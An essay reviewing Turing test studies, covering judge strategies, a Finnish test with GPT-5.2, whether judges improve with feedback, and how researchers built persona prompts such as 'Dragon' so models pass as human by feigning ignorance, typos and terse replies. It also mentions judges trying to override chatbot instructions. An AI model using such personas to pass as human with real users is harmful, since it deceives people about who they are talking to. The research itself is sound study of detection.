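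The same problem can affect any question that judges ask late in a game. ELIZA made up a quarter of the 2024 games, and judges identified it as a machine 78% of the time. If its strange replies led judges to change tactics, the new tactic would seem effective even if the replies had already convinced them. A cleaner comparison would use only each judge's opening question. The researchers assigned witnesses at random, so the opening question can't be a response to anything the witness did. The published version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* comes with full transcripts of a replication, which would allow this comparison.

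Comparing only opening questions would still leave differences between the judges. Someone who tries to override a chatbot's instructions probably knows more about chatbots than someone who asks about the weekend, and might also be better at judging the answers to ordinary questions. If so, teaching other judges to try overriding the instructions would help them less than the figures suggest.

Some of the figures also rest on few games. Only about 52 judges in 2024 asked about knowledge or reasoning, so at most that many asked about logic or maths. The margin of error on the 78% for logic is therefore at least about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from the 75% for human experience.

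Luck is a bigger problem when picking the best of many question types. Suppose the type of question makes no difference, so all 25 types have a true accuracy of 60%, and judges use each type in 20 games. The type with the highest score would still be expected to show an accuracy of about 80%. The 2023 coding scheme listed roughly 30 types, and some must have been rare. Sorting questions into types is also imprecise. When two people coded the same 100 games in 2024, on average 67% of the labels one person assigned were also in the other's list.

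Luck is a less convincing explanation for the results of questions about human experience, which did well in two separate studies before doing badly in a third. The change of format doesn't explain the decline well either, since such questions should be more useful to a judge who can compare two sets of claimed memories. The groups of judges differed, but Prolific workers took part in both 2024 and 2025. Most likely, the machines had become better at answering, but these studies can't establish that without retesting an old machine alongside the new ones.

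In 2024, Jones and Bergen proposed telling randomly chosen judges to use a type of question, which could settle whether it works. According to Dolan, training people to recognise machine-written text was still a suggestion for future research in 2026.

### A Finnish test with no time limit

Finnish ought to be harder for a language model than English, because models learn from much less Finnish text and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also note that Finns have one of Europe's highest rates of AI use, so many would know what a chatbot sounds like. They registered their prediction that Finnish judges would beat chance before the analysis.

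A three-party test in May 2026 drew its participants from Tampere University's participant database. Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the experiment. Each was the judge in one game and, at the same time, the human witness in another. The judge typed a question and then saw two answers together, one from a person and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After each pair of answers, the judge chose which was the human's, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and explained the choice. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole exchange. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Judges could have asked dozens of questions, but the median judge asked five.

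Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and had it write a persona prompt that would make a language model a believable imitator. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, hesitates, forgets details and avoids lists and balanced arguments. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. That instruction removed a clue that judges in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues had relied on, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have helped the machine.

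They scored the judges with an identification ratio,

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

where a verdict with the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided. The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 at chance and −1 if every verdict is wrong. If undecided verdicts count as half right, accuracy is (1 + IR)/2, so a ratio of 0.20 corresponds to 60%.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, which gives a ratio of 0.03. Of the 178 verdicts on single rounds, 66 were correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, a ratio of −0.02. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so GPT-5.2 passed by the criterion in the registered plan.

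This criterion is loose with 36 judges. The 95% confidence interval for the final ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, which corresponds to 35% to 68% accuracy, so judges who were right two times in three could have produced this result. The test also didn't include a weak machine like ELIZA to check whether the judges could identify any machine. Still, the judges don't seem to have guessed at random, because their accuracy in single rounds varied with the evidence they relied on.

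Segersven and Henttonen sorted the rounds by what the judge based the decision on, regardless of the question's topic. Linguistic identification relies on slang, grammar and style. Selfhood identification relies on signs of a personal life, such as memories, tastes and routines. Technical identification relies on judges' beliefs about what language models can do and how they tend to behave. Situated identification relies on signs that the witness has a body and is in a particular place. In sequential identification, the judge compares an answer with what the witness said earlier.

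| Basis of the decision | Judges who used it at least once | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 83% | 58 | −0.35 |
| Selfhood | 78% | 73 | 0.14 |
| Technical | 50% | 24 | 0.29 |
| Situated | 39% | 14 | 0.00 |
| Sequential | 17% | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges began with linguistic evidence, and those who relied on it were wrong far more often than right. Technical identification had the highest ratio of right to wrong judgments, but with only 24 rounds it fell just short of significance (p = 0.059), although it is listed as significant in one of the paper's tables. The small advantage of selfhood identification was significant (p = 0.043). The two researchers initially disagreed about the category of 39% of the rounds, so the boundaries are unclear.

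In Segersven and Henttonen's study, judges explicitly cited colloquial language in 23 rounds, always as a sign that the witness was human. Of the verdicts in those rounds, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen present one exchange as representative of how linguistic evidence misled the judges. The judge asked what tips the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness advised not worrying so much about what others think, and doing the things you like even if they're a bit embarrassing. The other would have started exercising earlier and bought Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge took the first to be human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, and didn't comment on the content.

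### Knowing the group and knowing the machine

The Finnish test comes from sociological research that has used Turing's format for two decades to study social groups, and at first had nothing to do with computers. Someone from outside a community tries to pass as a member, and a real member asks the questions. An outsider can read about the group beforehand, but will usually lack the tacit knowledge that members pick up by living or working in it for years.

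In the account that Segersven and Henttonen draw from this research, the result depends on the imitator's fluency in the group's way of talking and the judge's ability to find and apply criteria that separate members from outsiders. The judge succeeds when this ability exceeds the imitator's fluency. A member may know the group well and still judge badly, for example by asking questions that any outsider could answer after an evening's reading.

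In an earlier game of this kind, second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority, even though they had grown up in Finland. A language model trained mostly on other languages might well do worse, which was one reason to expect GPT-5.2 to fail.

In games between people, language had consistently been the most reliable evidence, because members noticed when an outsider's phrasing was slightly off. Judges in the Finnish test also relied on language, but it misled them because the machine could write colloquial Finnish. They knew Finnish well enough, but they underestimated what a language model could do. Segersven and Henttonen therefore add AI literacy, meaning realistic expectations of what current systems can do, to the factors that determine the result. They also add the machine's prompt.

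Specialist groups may have better criteria. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the language model in Segersven and Arminen's (2025) Turing test among rock climbers was fluent in climbing slang and knew the facts, but couldn't talk convincingly about embodied experiences such as fear and the discipline of training. A climber who has been frightened on a rock face can ask about it and will know what a real answer sounds like, but most judges have no similar way to check a stranger's account of the weekend.

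This could explain why evidence of a body and a location did not help the Finnish judges, whose ratio for it was exactly zero, since they were strangers who might have had little in common beyond the language. With only 14 such rounds, though, chance is an equally good explanation. The comparison also involves different machines as well as different groups, and the climbers' result may not hold for newer models.

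This account is circular if the only evidence that a judge's ability exceeded the machine's fluency is that the judge won. Researchers can test it by measuring ability and fluency separately, much as Zhao and colleagues did for written answers with their classifier. The Finnish researchers came closer to this than most people who run live tests because they recorded the basis of every decision, but they had no independent measure of how much the answers gave away.

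If this account is right, the same machine could also have different pass rates with a group of climbers and a group of strangers, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. The gap between undergraduates and Prolific workers in San Diego may be an example.

### How much better judges could do

Judges read at least one clue in the Finnish answers backwards. Of the 23 rounds where someone cited colloquial language, 17 ended in a definite choice, and picking the less colloquial answer would have been right in 15 of those. In a three-party test, judges who learned to reverse a reliably misleading clue could use it as well as a reliably helpful one.

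This is hindsight, and it depends on one model and one prompt. A prompt that asked for ordinary written Finnish could remove the clue or reverse it again. The 23 rounds also came from only 16 judges, so they are not all independent.

Ignoring linguistic evidence would have achieved much less. In the 120 rounds that judges decided on other grounds, the ratio was about 0.13, or 57% accuracy. Even technical identification, at 0.29, corresponds to about 65%. If these figures reflect the value of the evidence and not the kind of judge who used it, judges who stopped relying on linguistic evidence would have moved from chance to slightly above it, and would have needed different questions to do much better.

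Another experiment suggests that judges don't gain much from the questions they currently choose. *Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, compared judges in a two-party test with people who only read the transcripts. The readers came from the same pool of participants and got the benefit of any good question the original judge had asked. But the original judges could also follow up on whatever seemed suspicious and choose questions whose answers they knew how to assess, which should have given them an advantage.

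The original judges were right in 64% of games and the readers in 60% of their verdicts, a difference that was not statistically significant. The readers did slightly better than the judges at identifying human witnesses (73% against 71%) but worse at identifying machines (53% against 60%). An earlier version of the experiment found a larger gap of about 16 points, possibly because its readers and judges came from different populations.

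Rathi and colleagues suggest that choosing the questions may matter less than one would expect, or that the judges may not have made full use of the chance to choose them. The second explanation seems more plausible given how much time judges in the other San Diego studies spent on small talk. Anyone can interpret an answer about the weekend about as well as the person who asked, so asking the question gives a judge no advantage. But the gap would be just as small if the judges had tried hard and found no better question, so the experiment can't show that better questions were available.

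Lay judges could probably improve, but it is very uncertain by how much. The strongest evidence comes from the climbers, though it covers only one hobby and one model. The San Diego figures on logic, odd remarks and overriding instructions also suggest they could, but those figures are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues also found clues in written answers that judges had not used.

Judges who go by how sure they feel might give up an approach that works. In the Finnish test, selfhood identification was one of the few approaches that helped, but judges who had used it at least once were less confident in their final verdicts than those who never had.

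## Whether judges improve with practice, knowledge and feedback

The strongest evidence that judges improve with practice comes from the public test that Jones and Bergen ran in 2023. After every game, the website showed judges whether the witness was a person or a machine. Without that feedback, a judge has little to learn from except a feeling of confidence. Players could also return for as many games as they liked.

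### The public test of 2023

A total of 1,979 people completed 6,845 games. Sometimes only one person was online, so the website gave that person one machine after another, and feedback from players suggested they stopped expecting a human. The researchers therefore removed 2,104 games in which the judge's last three opponents had all been machines. They also removed 11 games in which the judge knew the witness, leaving 4,730.

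In these games, judges who had played more were more accurate. Jones and Bergen fitted a regression that predicted accuracy from the number of games played and let the rate of improvement differ between judges. The estimated effect was 7.43 times its standard error (z = 7.43), so luck is not a plausible explanation. The effect may still be small, because even a small improvement can produce a large z over thousands of games.

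These judges don't seem to have become more accurate just by saying "AI" more often, although that would have helped because 83% of the analysed games had a machine witness. Judges who only grew more suspicious would have rejected more real people, but accuracy with human witnesses also improved (z = 2.52), though less clearly than with machines (z = 7.15). Some of the improvement with human witnesses may have come from the witnesses themselves, who were also players getting practice.

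The researchers published pass rates for judges' first games alongside the rates for all games. A GPT-4 prompt called November passed in 43% of first games and 31% of all games. Dragon, the most successful prompt, passed in 51% of first games and 50% of all games. These similar rates don't show that experience made no difference, because 709 of Dragon's 855 games were judges' first games and so count in both rates. Subtracting the first games from the total allows a fairer comparison between first and later games, although the results are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

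| Witness | Pass rate in judges' first games | Pass rate in later games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Dragon prompt | 51% (709 games) | 43% (146 games) |
| GPT-4, November prompt | 43% (87 games) | 28% (359 games) |
| ELIZA | 15% (39 games) | 24% (132 games) |
| Real people | 63% (308 games) | 68% (485 games) |

Experienced judges were better at detecting both GPT-4 prompts, November and Dragon, and correctly judged slightly more real people to be human. The drop in November's pass rate is larger than chance would easily explain, and the drop in Dragon's is borderline. ELIZA passed more often against experienced judges, but it passed in only six of its 39 first games, and three more passes there would have nearly closed the gap.

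The table also shows a problem with the regression: beginners and regulars met different opponents. This happened because the website's software favoured machines that had already fooled many judges, and the researchers released machines in batches. Among the 13 machines with published figures, which account for about half of all games against machines, Dragon was the hardest to identify. It was the opponent in 68% of first games but only 16% of later ones. If each machine had passed at its overall rate in both first and later games, accuracy against these machines would still have risen from about 58% to 69%. It actually rose from about 56% to 72%.

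Easier opponents could therefore account for more than half of the apparent improvement against these machines. In describing their regression, Jones and Bergen mention the judge and the number of games but not which machine the judge faced. Adjusting for the machine leaves a gain of roughly five to seven percentage points.

Even that gain may not be a general skill. Jones and Bergen used 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and regular players could meet the same one again. When they sorted the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, one category was that the judge recognised the persona. A player who has learned that a particular sarcastic persona is always a machine will catch it next time, but will be no better prepared for a new one.

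The evidence about longer practice also comes from only about one participant in eight, since 47% played once and 88% played fewer than four games. Those who kept playing may have been better judges from the start, or may have continued because they were winning. A regression that follows each judge can only partly correct for this, because there is no data on how much those who left after one game would have improved.

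Judges who reported knowing more about language models were more accurate (z = 2.59). Most of the difference was between people who knew nothing and people who knew at least a little. Age, education and how often people used chatbots made no detectable difference.

The result for knowledge is fragile, however. Jones and Bergen repeated the analysis with sensitivity (d′) instead of raw accuracy and described the results as similar, but no effect remained significant. The reanalysis may have been too crude to detect an effect, because their formula gives a judge who played a single game one of only two scores, about 0.67 for a correct verdict or −0.67 for a wrong one.

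### Later tests without feedback

In 2024, Jones and Bergen predicted that judges who knew more about language models would be better at identifying them. They found no such effect, and frequent chatbot users did no better than others. Younger judges were more accurate, which the researchers thought might reflect greater exposure to new technology. Each judge played only once, so the study provides no evidence about whether judges improve with practice.

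In the 2025 three-party study, Jones and Bergen found no characteristic that predicted accuracy in both groups. Age no longer predicted accuracy, and neither did knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use. Accuracy rose with the number of games played among Prolific workers (p = 0.03) but not significantly among undergraduates. They checked about nine characteristics in each group, so they could expect roughly one "significant" result by chance.

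These judges had little opportunity to learn. Three-quarters of them judged four games, the rest judged fewer, and the researchers told them who was human only after the last round. Each judge had usually met both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 using the same persona prompt by then. Accuracy did not improve significantly from the first encounter to the second in either group, though the second should have been easier if familiarity with a persona is enough.

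Four games might be too few. Rathi and colleagues had 50 people each judge 50 conversations, although these judges read transcripts instead of asking questions. They did not find out how they were doing until the end, and they did not improve over the 50 trials. Knowing more about language models or using them more did not help either.

The readers correctly identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they judged GPT-4o to be human in 84% of verdicts, more often than they did real people, when it ran with a prompt from the 2023 test that made it informal and prone to spelling mistakes. A reader who trusts this casual style will keep making the same mistake and see no reason to stop.

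Judges don't seem able to make up for missing feedback by noticing their own errors. In Rathi and colleagues' study, people who thought they had done well were no more accurate than people who thought they had done badly. In the 2025 three-party test, undergraduates' estimates of their own accuracy were somewhat informative, but Prolific workers' estimates were not.

Two recent studies also tracked people's judgments over a series of news articles. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) reports that participants' average rating on a scale from human to machine shifted early in a session and then levelled off, and interprets this as learning. However, ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly on average, so the shift may only reflect a growing bias towards one answer.

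Loth and colleagues report that performance declined after about 30 articles, which they attribute to fatigue. The decline is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it because its figures are hard to reconcile. They report that the median participant judged 12 articles and that nobody judged fewer than five, but 1,054 such participants would have made at least 5,270 judgments, and the study had 2,318.

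Feedback is the most obvious difference between the 2023 test and the later ones, and it fits the earlier account of how a judge searches for good questions. But the 2023 judges were also volunteers who chose to keep playing, and their opponents changed. To find out whether feedback causes learning, researchers have to randomly give it to some people and withhold it from others.

### Training people to recognise machine-written text

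Early attempts at training were discouraging. Clark and colleagues (2021) gave people one of three kinds of short training before asking them to recognise text by the language model GPT-3: instructions about which clues were useful and which were misleading, examples with the useful clues explained, or a correctly labelled pair of texts to compare. Only the examples had a significant effect, according to Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion about authorship in Amazon reviews, puts accuracy after training at only about 55%.

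Milička and colleagues instead explained nothing and let people find the clues themselves. They used 672 pairs of short Czech passages on matching topics. To make each pair, they gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a text by a person and told it to continue in the same style. They then cut a passage of about 100 words from GPT-4o's continuation and another from the person's.

The participants were 254 native speakers of Czech, mostly university students and graduates. Each saw 17 random pairs of passages, plus three attention-check pairs, and had to say which passage in each pair a person had written. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. After each answer, one group saw the correct labels for both passages and their own success rate so far. The other group saw only their overall result at the end.

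People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for people without it. Accuracy rose over the session only in the feedback group, by an estimated 0.053 in log-odds per trial, or very roughly from a little over 50% at the start to about 75% by the twentieth pair. The rise was uneven, and the feedback group's advantage became consistent only in the second half of the session.

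This is the best evidence that feedback causes learning, because judges were randomly assigned to receive it. It also shows that lay judges can clearly improve within 20 pairs. A clue takes hundreds of trials to confirm if people and machines differ on it only slightly, so such quick improvement suggests that they differed fairly widely on at least some clues in these passages.

Feedback probably helped in large part by showing people which of their beliefs were false. Both groups tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, but this tendency was much weaker in the group that got feedback. People without feedback also did better when the machine's passage had many nouns and few verbs, and worse when it was livelier than the original, presumably because they expected machines to write stiffly. A few of them were wrong almost every time, as you would expect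 if they consistently applied a false rule, but nobody in the feedback group did that badly.

Feedback also made participants' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Without feedback, those who gave a 7 were right less than half the time, while those who gave a 7 with feedback were usually right. Average confidence was almost the same in the two groups, so feedback didn't simply make people more cautious.

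How often participants used AI made no difference in either group. In the feedback group, people with a computer science background did better than those from the humanities or natural sciences, but only 11 people in the whole experiment had that background.

The experiment used only GPT-4o, with settings that made its output as predictable as possible, and tested people on the same kind of text they had practised on. It therefore can't show whether they had learned about machine writing in general or only about GPT-4o's Czech. The researchers also didn't retest anyone later. If the skill fades within a month or fails with the next model, it will do little to make a test harder from year to year.

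### Why some frequent users are so good

The most impressive judges of machine-written text received no training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, first asked five freelancers to each label 60 articles as human or machine. Half were from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o had written the other half from the same headlines. Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. They labelled 57% of GPT-4o's articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing.

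The fifth, who edited text from language models every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did well too. These five experts later judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o1-pro, as well as articles that the researchers had altered to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. Their individual accuracy averaged about 91%, which is the more relevant figure for a test with a single judge.

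Nobody told the experts which answers were correct, but they had presumably received feedback before the experiment began. Somebody who uses a chatbot for writing knows which text it wrote, so years of editing its drafts amount to thousands of labelled examples. The experts' results therefore may not contradict the results on feedback.

Frequent chatbot users had no advantage in the 2024 and 2025 Turing tests or in the Czech experiment, possibly because a question about frequency of use doesn't distinguish people who ask for recipes from people who rewrite a chatbot's paragraphs for a living. In the comparison by Russell and colleagues, the advantage depended on using language models for writing, and people who used them only for other purposes did badly. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, frequent users had only a partial advantage. It might be more useful to ask Turing test judges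 how often they edit a chatbot's writing.

Five people are too few to estimate how common the skill is. The researchers also looked for people who resembled their best performer, and freelance editors may already read more carefully than most people. The study shows that some people are very good at detecting AI-generated text, but not that using ChatGPT makes ordinary people good at it.

The experts' skill mostly carried over to unfamiliar models. Four of the five had never used Claude, and three of these still identified at least 96.7% of its articles. The fourth identified 80% and wrongly labelled 30% of the human articles as AI-written, apparently because this expert relied on a list of words that ChatGPT overuses and didn't know which words Claude overuses.

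Another expert caught at least 87% of the machine's articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-pro's, and none after the researchers told o1-pro to hide the usual signs. The expert had taken contractions and slang as evidence of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The confidence intervals on 30 articles are wide, but not nearly wide enough to explain a fall from 87% to 17%. Experience with one generation of models can therefore become a handicap within a few months. Zhao and colleagues suspected the same because judges relied on length.

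Training with feedback and years of professional use have both produced good detectors, though this was with models from 2024. Evidence on newer models is thinner. The judges who struggled with GPT-5's answers in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues had no training, and it is unknown how much 20 labelled pairs would have helped them.

### From reading to questioning

The Czech experiment resembles a three-party test in that the participant sees one human passage and one machine passage and has to pick the human's. If feedback helped judges in a three-party test as much as it helped these participants, it would lower a machine's pass rate by about ten percentage points.

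Some of the benefit of training people to read transcripts may carry over to live judging. Rathi and colleagues found that people who only read a conversation were almost as accurate as the judges who had conducted it. If live judges rely mostly on the same impressions as readers, the training should help them too.

But readers in the training studies had much more text to judge. The articles that Russell and colleagues used were up to 1,000 words long. Their experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and the style of quotations in 22%. A machine in a Turing test can avoid most of these clues by keeping its replies short. The 2025 study used a persona prompt that instructed the models to keep most replies under five words, and it limited messages to 300 characters. Words that experts recognise as signs of ChatGPT, such as "testament", will rarely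 appear in such short messages.

Most of the machines in the training studies weren't posing as people. GPT-4o continued a Czech text and wrote news articles in its ordinary style. Turing test prompts often ask for slang and careless punctuation, similar to the informality that misled Russell and colleagues' third annotator. Feedback should still help in principle, since people can learn that neither slang nor stiff prose is a reliable clue. But the remaining clues may differ less between humans and machines, and so take longer to find.

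A live judge also receives feedback more slowly. Seventeen pairs of passages fit easily into one sitting, while 17 five-minute games would take 85 minutes, plus any time spent waiting for opponents. The judge also gives only one verdict per game, after several questions, so a judge who was right may not know which question helped. Rereading the labelled conversation would help, but the researchers would have to allow time for it.

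Training in reading also doesn't teach judges which questions to ask. Someone who is good at spotting machine-written answers may still ask questions that people and machines answer alike. The 2023 public test is the best evidence on live questioning with feedback. After adjusting for the change of opponents, the gain there is slightly smaller than in the Czech experiment. The two gains are similar enough to suggest that feedback improves a lay judge's performance by roughly five to ten points within a session or a few games. This is my best estimate from thin evidence, and it applies only while the machine stays the same.

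### Whether the public has learned

Judges could learn to recognise language models from everyday life, even if the organisers never train them. Repeating the San Diego experiment every year with new participants would test this, provided that developers stopped changing today's models and the public kept using them. If people gradually learn how these models talk, each model's pass rate should fall from one year to the next.

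Nobody has run this experiment, but ELIZA's results are a rough substitute because the San Diego researchers used a version of the same script in all three of their main tests.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Two-party | Two-party | Three-party |
| ELIZA's pass rate | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 16–28% | 15–31% | 16–30% |
| Real people's pass rate against the same judges | 66% | 67% | 77% when paired with ELIZA |

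The similar pass rates do not show that the public learned nothing in two years during which chatbots became commonplace. The intervals are wide enough to allow for a fall of several points, and a given pass rate means different things in the two formats. If judges in a three-party test accepted people 66% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time, and guessed at random whenever both witnesses seemed human or both seemed like machines, ELIZA would pass in 28% of games. It passed in 23%. The difference could reflect better judges, the advantage of comparing two witnesses directly, or luck.

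The judges' experience also differed, since many of the 2023 games came from repeat players and everyone in 2024 played once. In first games alone, ELIZA's 2023 pass rate was 15%, and using that figure would make the series rise instead of staying flat. There were only 39 first games, though, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 30%.

A larger problem is that ELIZA is unlike the machines the public has been learning about. Jones and Bergen noted in 2023 that it lacks the wordiness and helpfulness of modern language models, and that some judges thought it was too bad to be a current AI. Similar expectations misled some judges in 2025. Experience with ChatGPT can therefore make ELIZA seem more human, though it may also help people notice that ELIZA ignores what they say. These effects could cancel out, so the pass rate could stay steady even if judges' ideas about machines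 had changed a great deal.

GPT-4 with the Dragon prompt is a more relevant comparison. It passed in 50% of games in 2023 and 54% in 2024, after Jones and Bergen altered the prompt slightly to tell it that it was a Prolific worker and to update the news. There is no sign of a fall, but the interval for 2024 runs from 44% to 63%, so a modest one could easily have gone undetected. The judges also changed from curious volunteers to paid participants, who may have been easier to fool.

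Such comparisons can be misleading. With the Dragon prompt, GPT-3.5 passed in 14% of 28 games in 2023 and in 50% of games a year later. The 2024 test used a version from January of that year, so this was probably a different model under the same name. Treating the two as the same model would make judges appear to have become much worse.

LLaMa-3.1 would be a better choice for a repeat, because Meta has published the model and researchers can store an exact copy. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45%, they would need about 1,600 games at each date, more than the 2025 study had for all six machines combined.

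## How machines and human witnesses adapt to the questions

The people who build a machine can learn from the transcripts and verdicts of the same games that teach judges about machines. In San Diego, the same researchers ran the games and wrote the machines' instructions, so they could see which witnesses fooled people, drop the ones that failed and try new wording. By contrast, most judges in their public test played fewer than four games.

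### How researchers found a persona that fools people

The 2023 website usually favored machines with good records. Before each game against a machine, the software drew a random score for every machine from a probability curve based on that machine's past wins and losses, weighted by the judges' confidence. The machine with the highest score played. New machines occasionally scored well too, because their short records left a wide range of possible scores. GPT-4 with the Dragon prompt played 855 games, while GPT-3.5 with a weak prompt called Victor played 21. Jones and Bergen also improved the typing delay and the handling of time and place as they went along.

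GPT-4's pass rate depended heavily on the prompt, ranging from 6% with the worst one to 50% with Dragon. Jones and Bergen also changed one feature at a time. Dragon's pass rate fell to 35% when they asked for only a few spelling and grammar mistakes instead of some, and to 30% when they made the model's choice of words less random. But with another prompt, the number of mistakes hardly mattered (24% with a few, 20% with none). The best combination would have been hard to guess without trying it on judges.

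The Dragon prompt describes a young, slightly cheeky person who heard about the website on TikTok, types in lowercase and uses only a word or two where possible. This person is bad at maths, doesn't know much and speaks no foreign languages. These traits give the model an excuse when judges test its logic or specialised knowledge or switch to another language, tactics that all seemed to work well for judges in the San Diego tests. The prompt also warns against dated slang and against too many abbreviations early in the conversation. Judges who called a witness a machine had often complained of mannerisms that sounded forced.

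Jones and Bergen arrived at the 2025 persona through a similar search, trying five prompts and seven models on the public website before the main experiment. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses transcripts from that experiment to test machine judges, describes the persona as an introverted, chill, nerdy college student who is into internet culture. Like Dragon, this student writes tersely, knows little and speaks only English.

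GPT-4.5 passed 73% of the time with the persona and 36% without it. The 73% comes from new games played after the persona prompt was chosen over others, so it isn't inflated by luck in the selection, which often makes the winning prompt look better than it is.

The 37-point gap is roughly four to seven times the five to ten points that, by my estimate, feedback seems to add to a lay judge's accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair, since the prompt drew on years of games with thousands of people, whereas the judges had one session. But the machine's side also benefits from this difference, because researchers can reuse everything they put into a prompt in the next game, while newly recruited judges start without any experience.

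Researchers have to count the prompt as part of the machine when they ask whether the test has become harder. If they retest GPT-4.5 with an improved persona prompt, they are testing a different machine, and the pass rate could stay the same even if judges have improved.

So far, people have done much of this learning for the models. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like". In the Finnish test, GPT-5.2 wrote nearly all of its own persona and judges did no better than chance, which suggests that this is changing. But the researchers didn't test the model without a persona, so nobody knows how much the one it wrote helped.

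A machine can also study the model it will imitate before the test. In one version of the game that Mitropolsky and colleagues designed for language models, the imitator first talks to a fresh copy of the model it must imitate. It can ask anything, with no limit on the conversation's length, to learn the other model's style and habits. The judge never sees this conversation and gets no such preparation.

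### How a question stops working

Developers can deal with a single question directly, as Jones and Bergen did when they put recent news into their prompts. This kind of fix is easy but narrow. If the prompt covers the national news, a judge can still ask about a local football match or yesterday's storm.

A model can also get better at a whole class of tasks. After that, no question that relies on the old weakness will help judges, even if it is reworded or completely new.

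A machine can also avoid the question. If it poses as a bored student who hates maths and speaks only English, it has a plausible reason not to multiply two numbers or reply in Portuguese, so the judge learns little about what the model can do. This works better when fewer people would answer the question themselves. Suppose a machine can't answer a certain question and always makes an excuse. In a three-party test, a judge relying on this question alone would be right 95% of the time if 90% of people would answer it, but 70% of the time if only 40% would.

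A persona also makes repeated refusals less suspicious. Three refusals from a friendly, talkative witness would give the judge three reasons for suspicion. But if the witness seems like a sulky teenager, the judge expects more refusals after the first, so the next two add little evidence. The judge's best response is to ask something that even a sulky teenager would answer.

These differences affect how long judges can keep up with the machines. Judges can get around a narrow fix by changing the question slightly, and around an evasion by asking something easier to answer. If a machine has become more capable in general, they have to look for a different weakness.

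### What happened to the best questions of 2023

In *Bot or Human?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tried to find questions that could expose a chatbot with a single answer. Some were easy for people and hard for language models. In one, the witness had to spell "peach" after replacing p with m, e with a, a with n, c with g and h with o. A person gets "mango", but GPT-3.5 answered "mnong". Other tasks were to count a letter in a 30-character string, make random changes to a row of zeros and ones, count the islands on a small map, or recognise ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). The other questions, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers, were easy for models and hard for people.

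Ten people each answered ten questions of each kind, with 10 seconds per question, or 30 for random edits and ASCII art. The researchers had GPT-4 answer directly, reason step by step before answering, or write a computer program to find the answer. The last two columns of the table give a judge's accuracy after one question in a three-party test, calculated from the scores with the formula used in the breakfast and small-talk examples.

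| Task | People | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4, with code | Judge accuracy, direct | Judge accuracy, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter | 100% | 21% | 33% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Spelling by substitution | 100% | 8% | 56% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Random edits | 100% | 6% | 13% | 100% | 97% | 50% |
| Counting islands | 100% | 7% | 10% | 100% | 97% | 50% |
| Finding pictures in ASCII art | 100% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
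| Recalling lists and obscure facts | 6% | 99% | 99% | Not tested | 97% | |
| Four-digit multiplication | 2% | 99% | 99% | Not tested | 99% | |

All of these questions would have been far better than small talk against GPT-4 answering directly, but four of them became useless once it could write and run code. GPT-4 used code only because Wang and colleagues told it to, though they thought it conceivable that future models could recognise by themselves which questions call for it.

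The questions in the bottom two rows are even easier to defeat. They expose a machine only if it answers as well as it can, so an instruction to say "I don't know" is enough to counter them. The Dragon prompt included a similar instruction in the same year.

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole set on the models of 2026, but studies of similar tasks give some idea of what would happen. Letter counting has become much less reliable at exposing machines. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) cites experiments in which accuracy rose from under 10% to between 90% and 98% when models processed words one character at a time and reasoned step by step. According to research cited in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), the improvement comes from explicit reasoning, not from larger models or extra training alone.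 The question still works on some machines. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), older open models such as LLaMA-3.2 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight fairly small models that anyone can download. One task was to give the length of a string. With four worked examples, accuracy in one model family rose with size, from 70% to 88% to 96%. Most of the larger models also scored at least 90% on other simple tasks, such as recognising palindromes.

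The remaining errors are more common in words split into many tokens, the chunks in which language models read text. A token often contains several letters, so the model doesn't see each letter separately. When models answered without reasoning first, they got the length of an English word right 97.7% of the time if it was a single token, but only 46.2% of the time if it had six or more. Reasoning first raised the second figure to 75%. A judge who still wants to ask about letters would therefore do better with long, unusual words.

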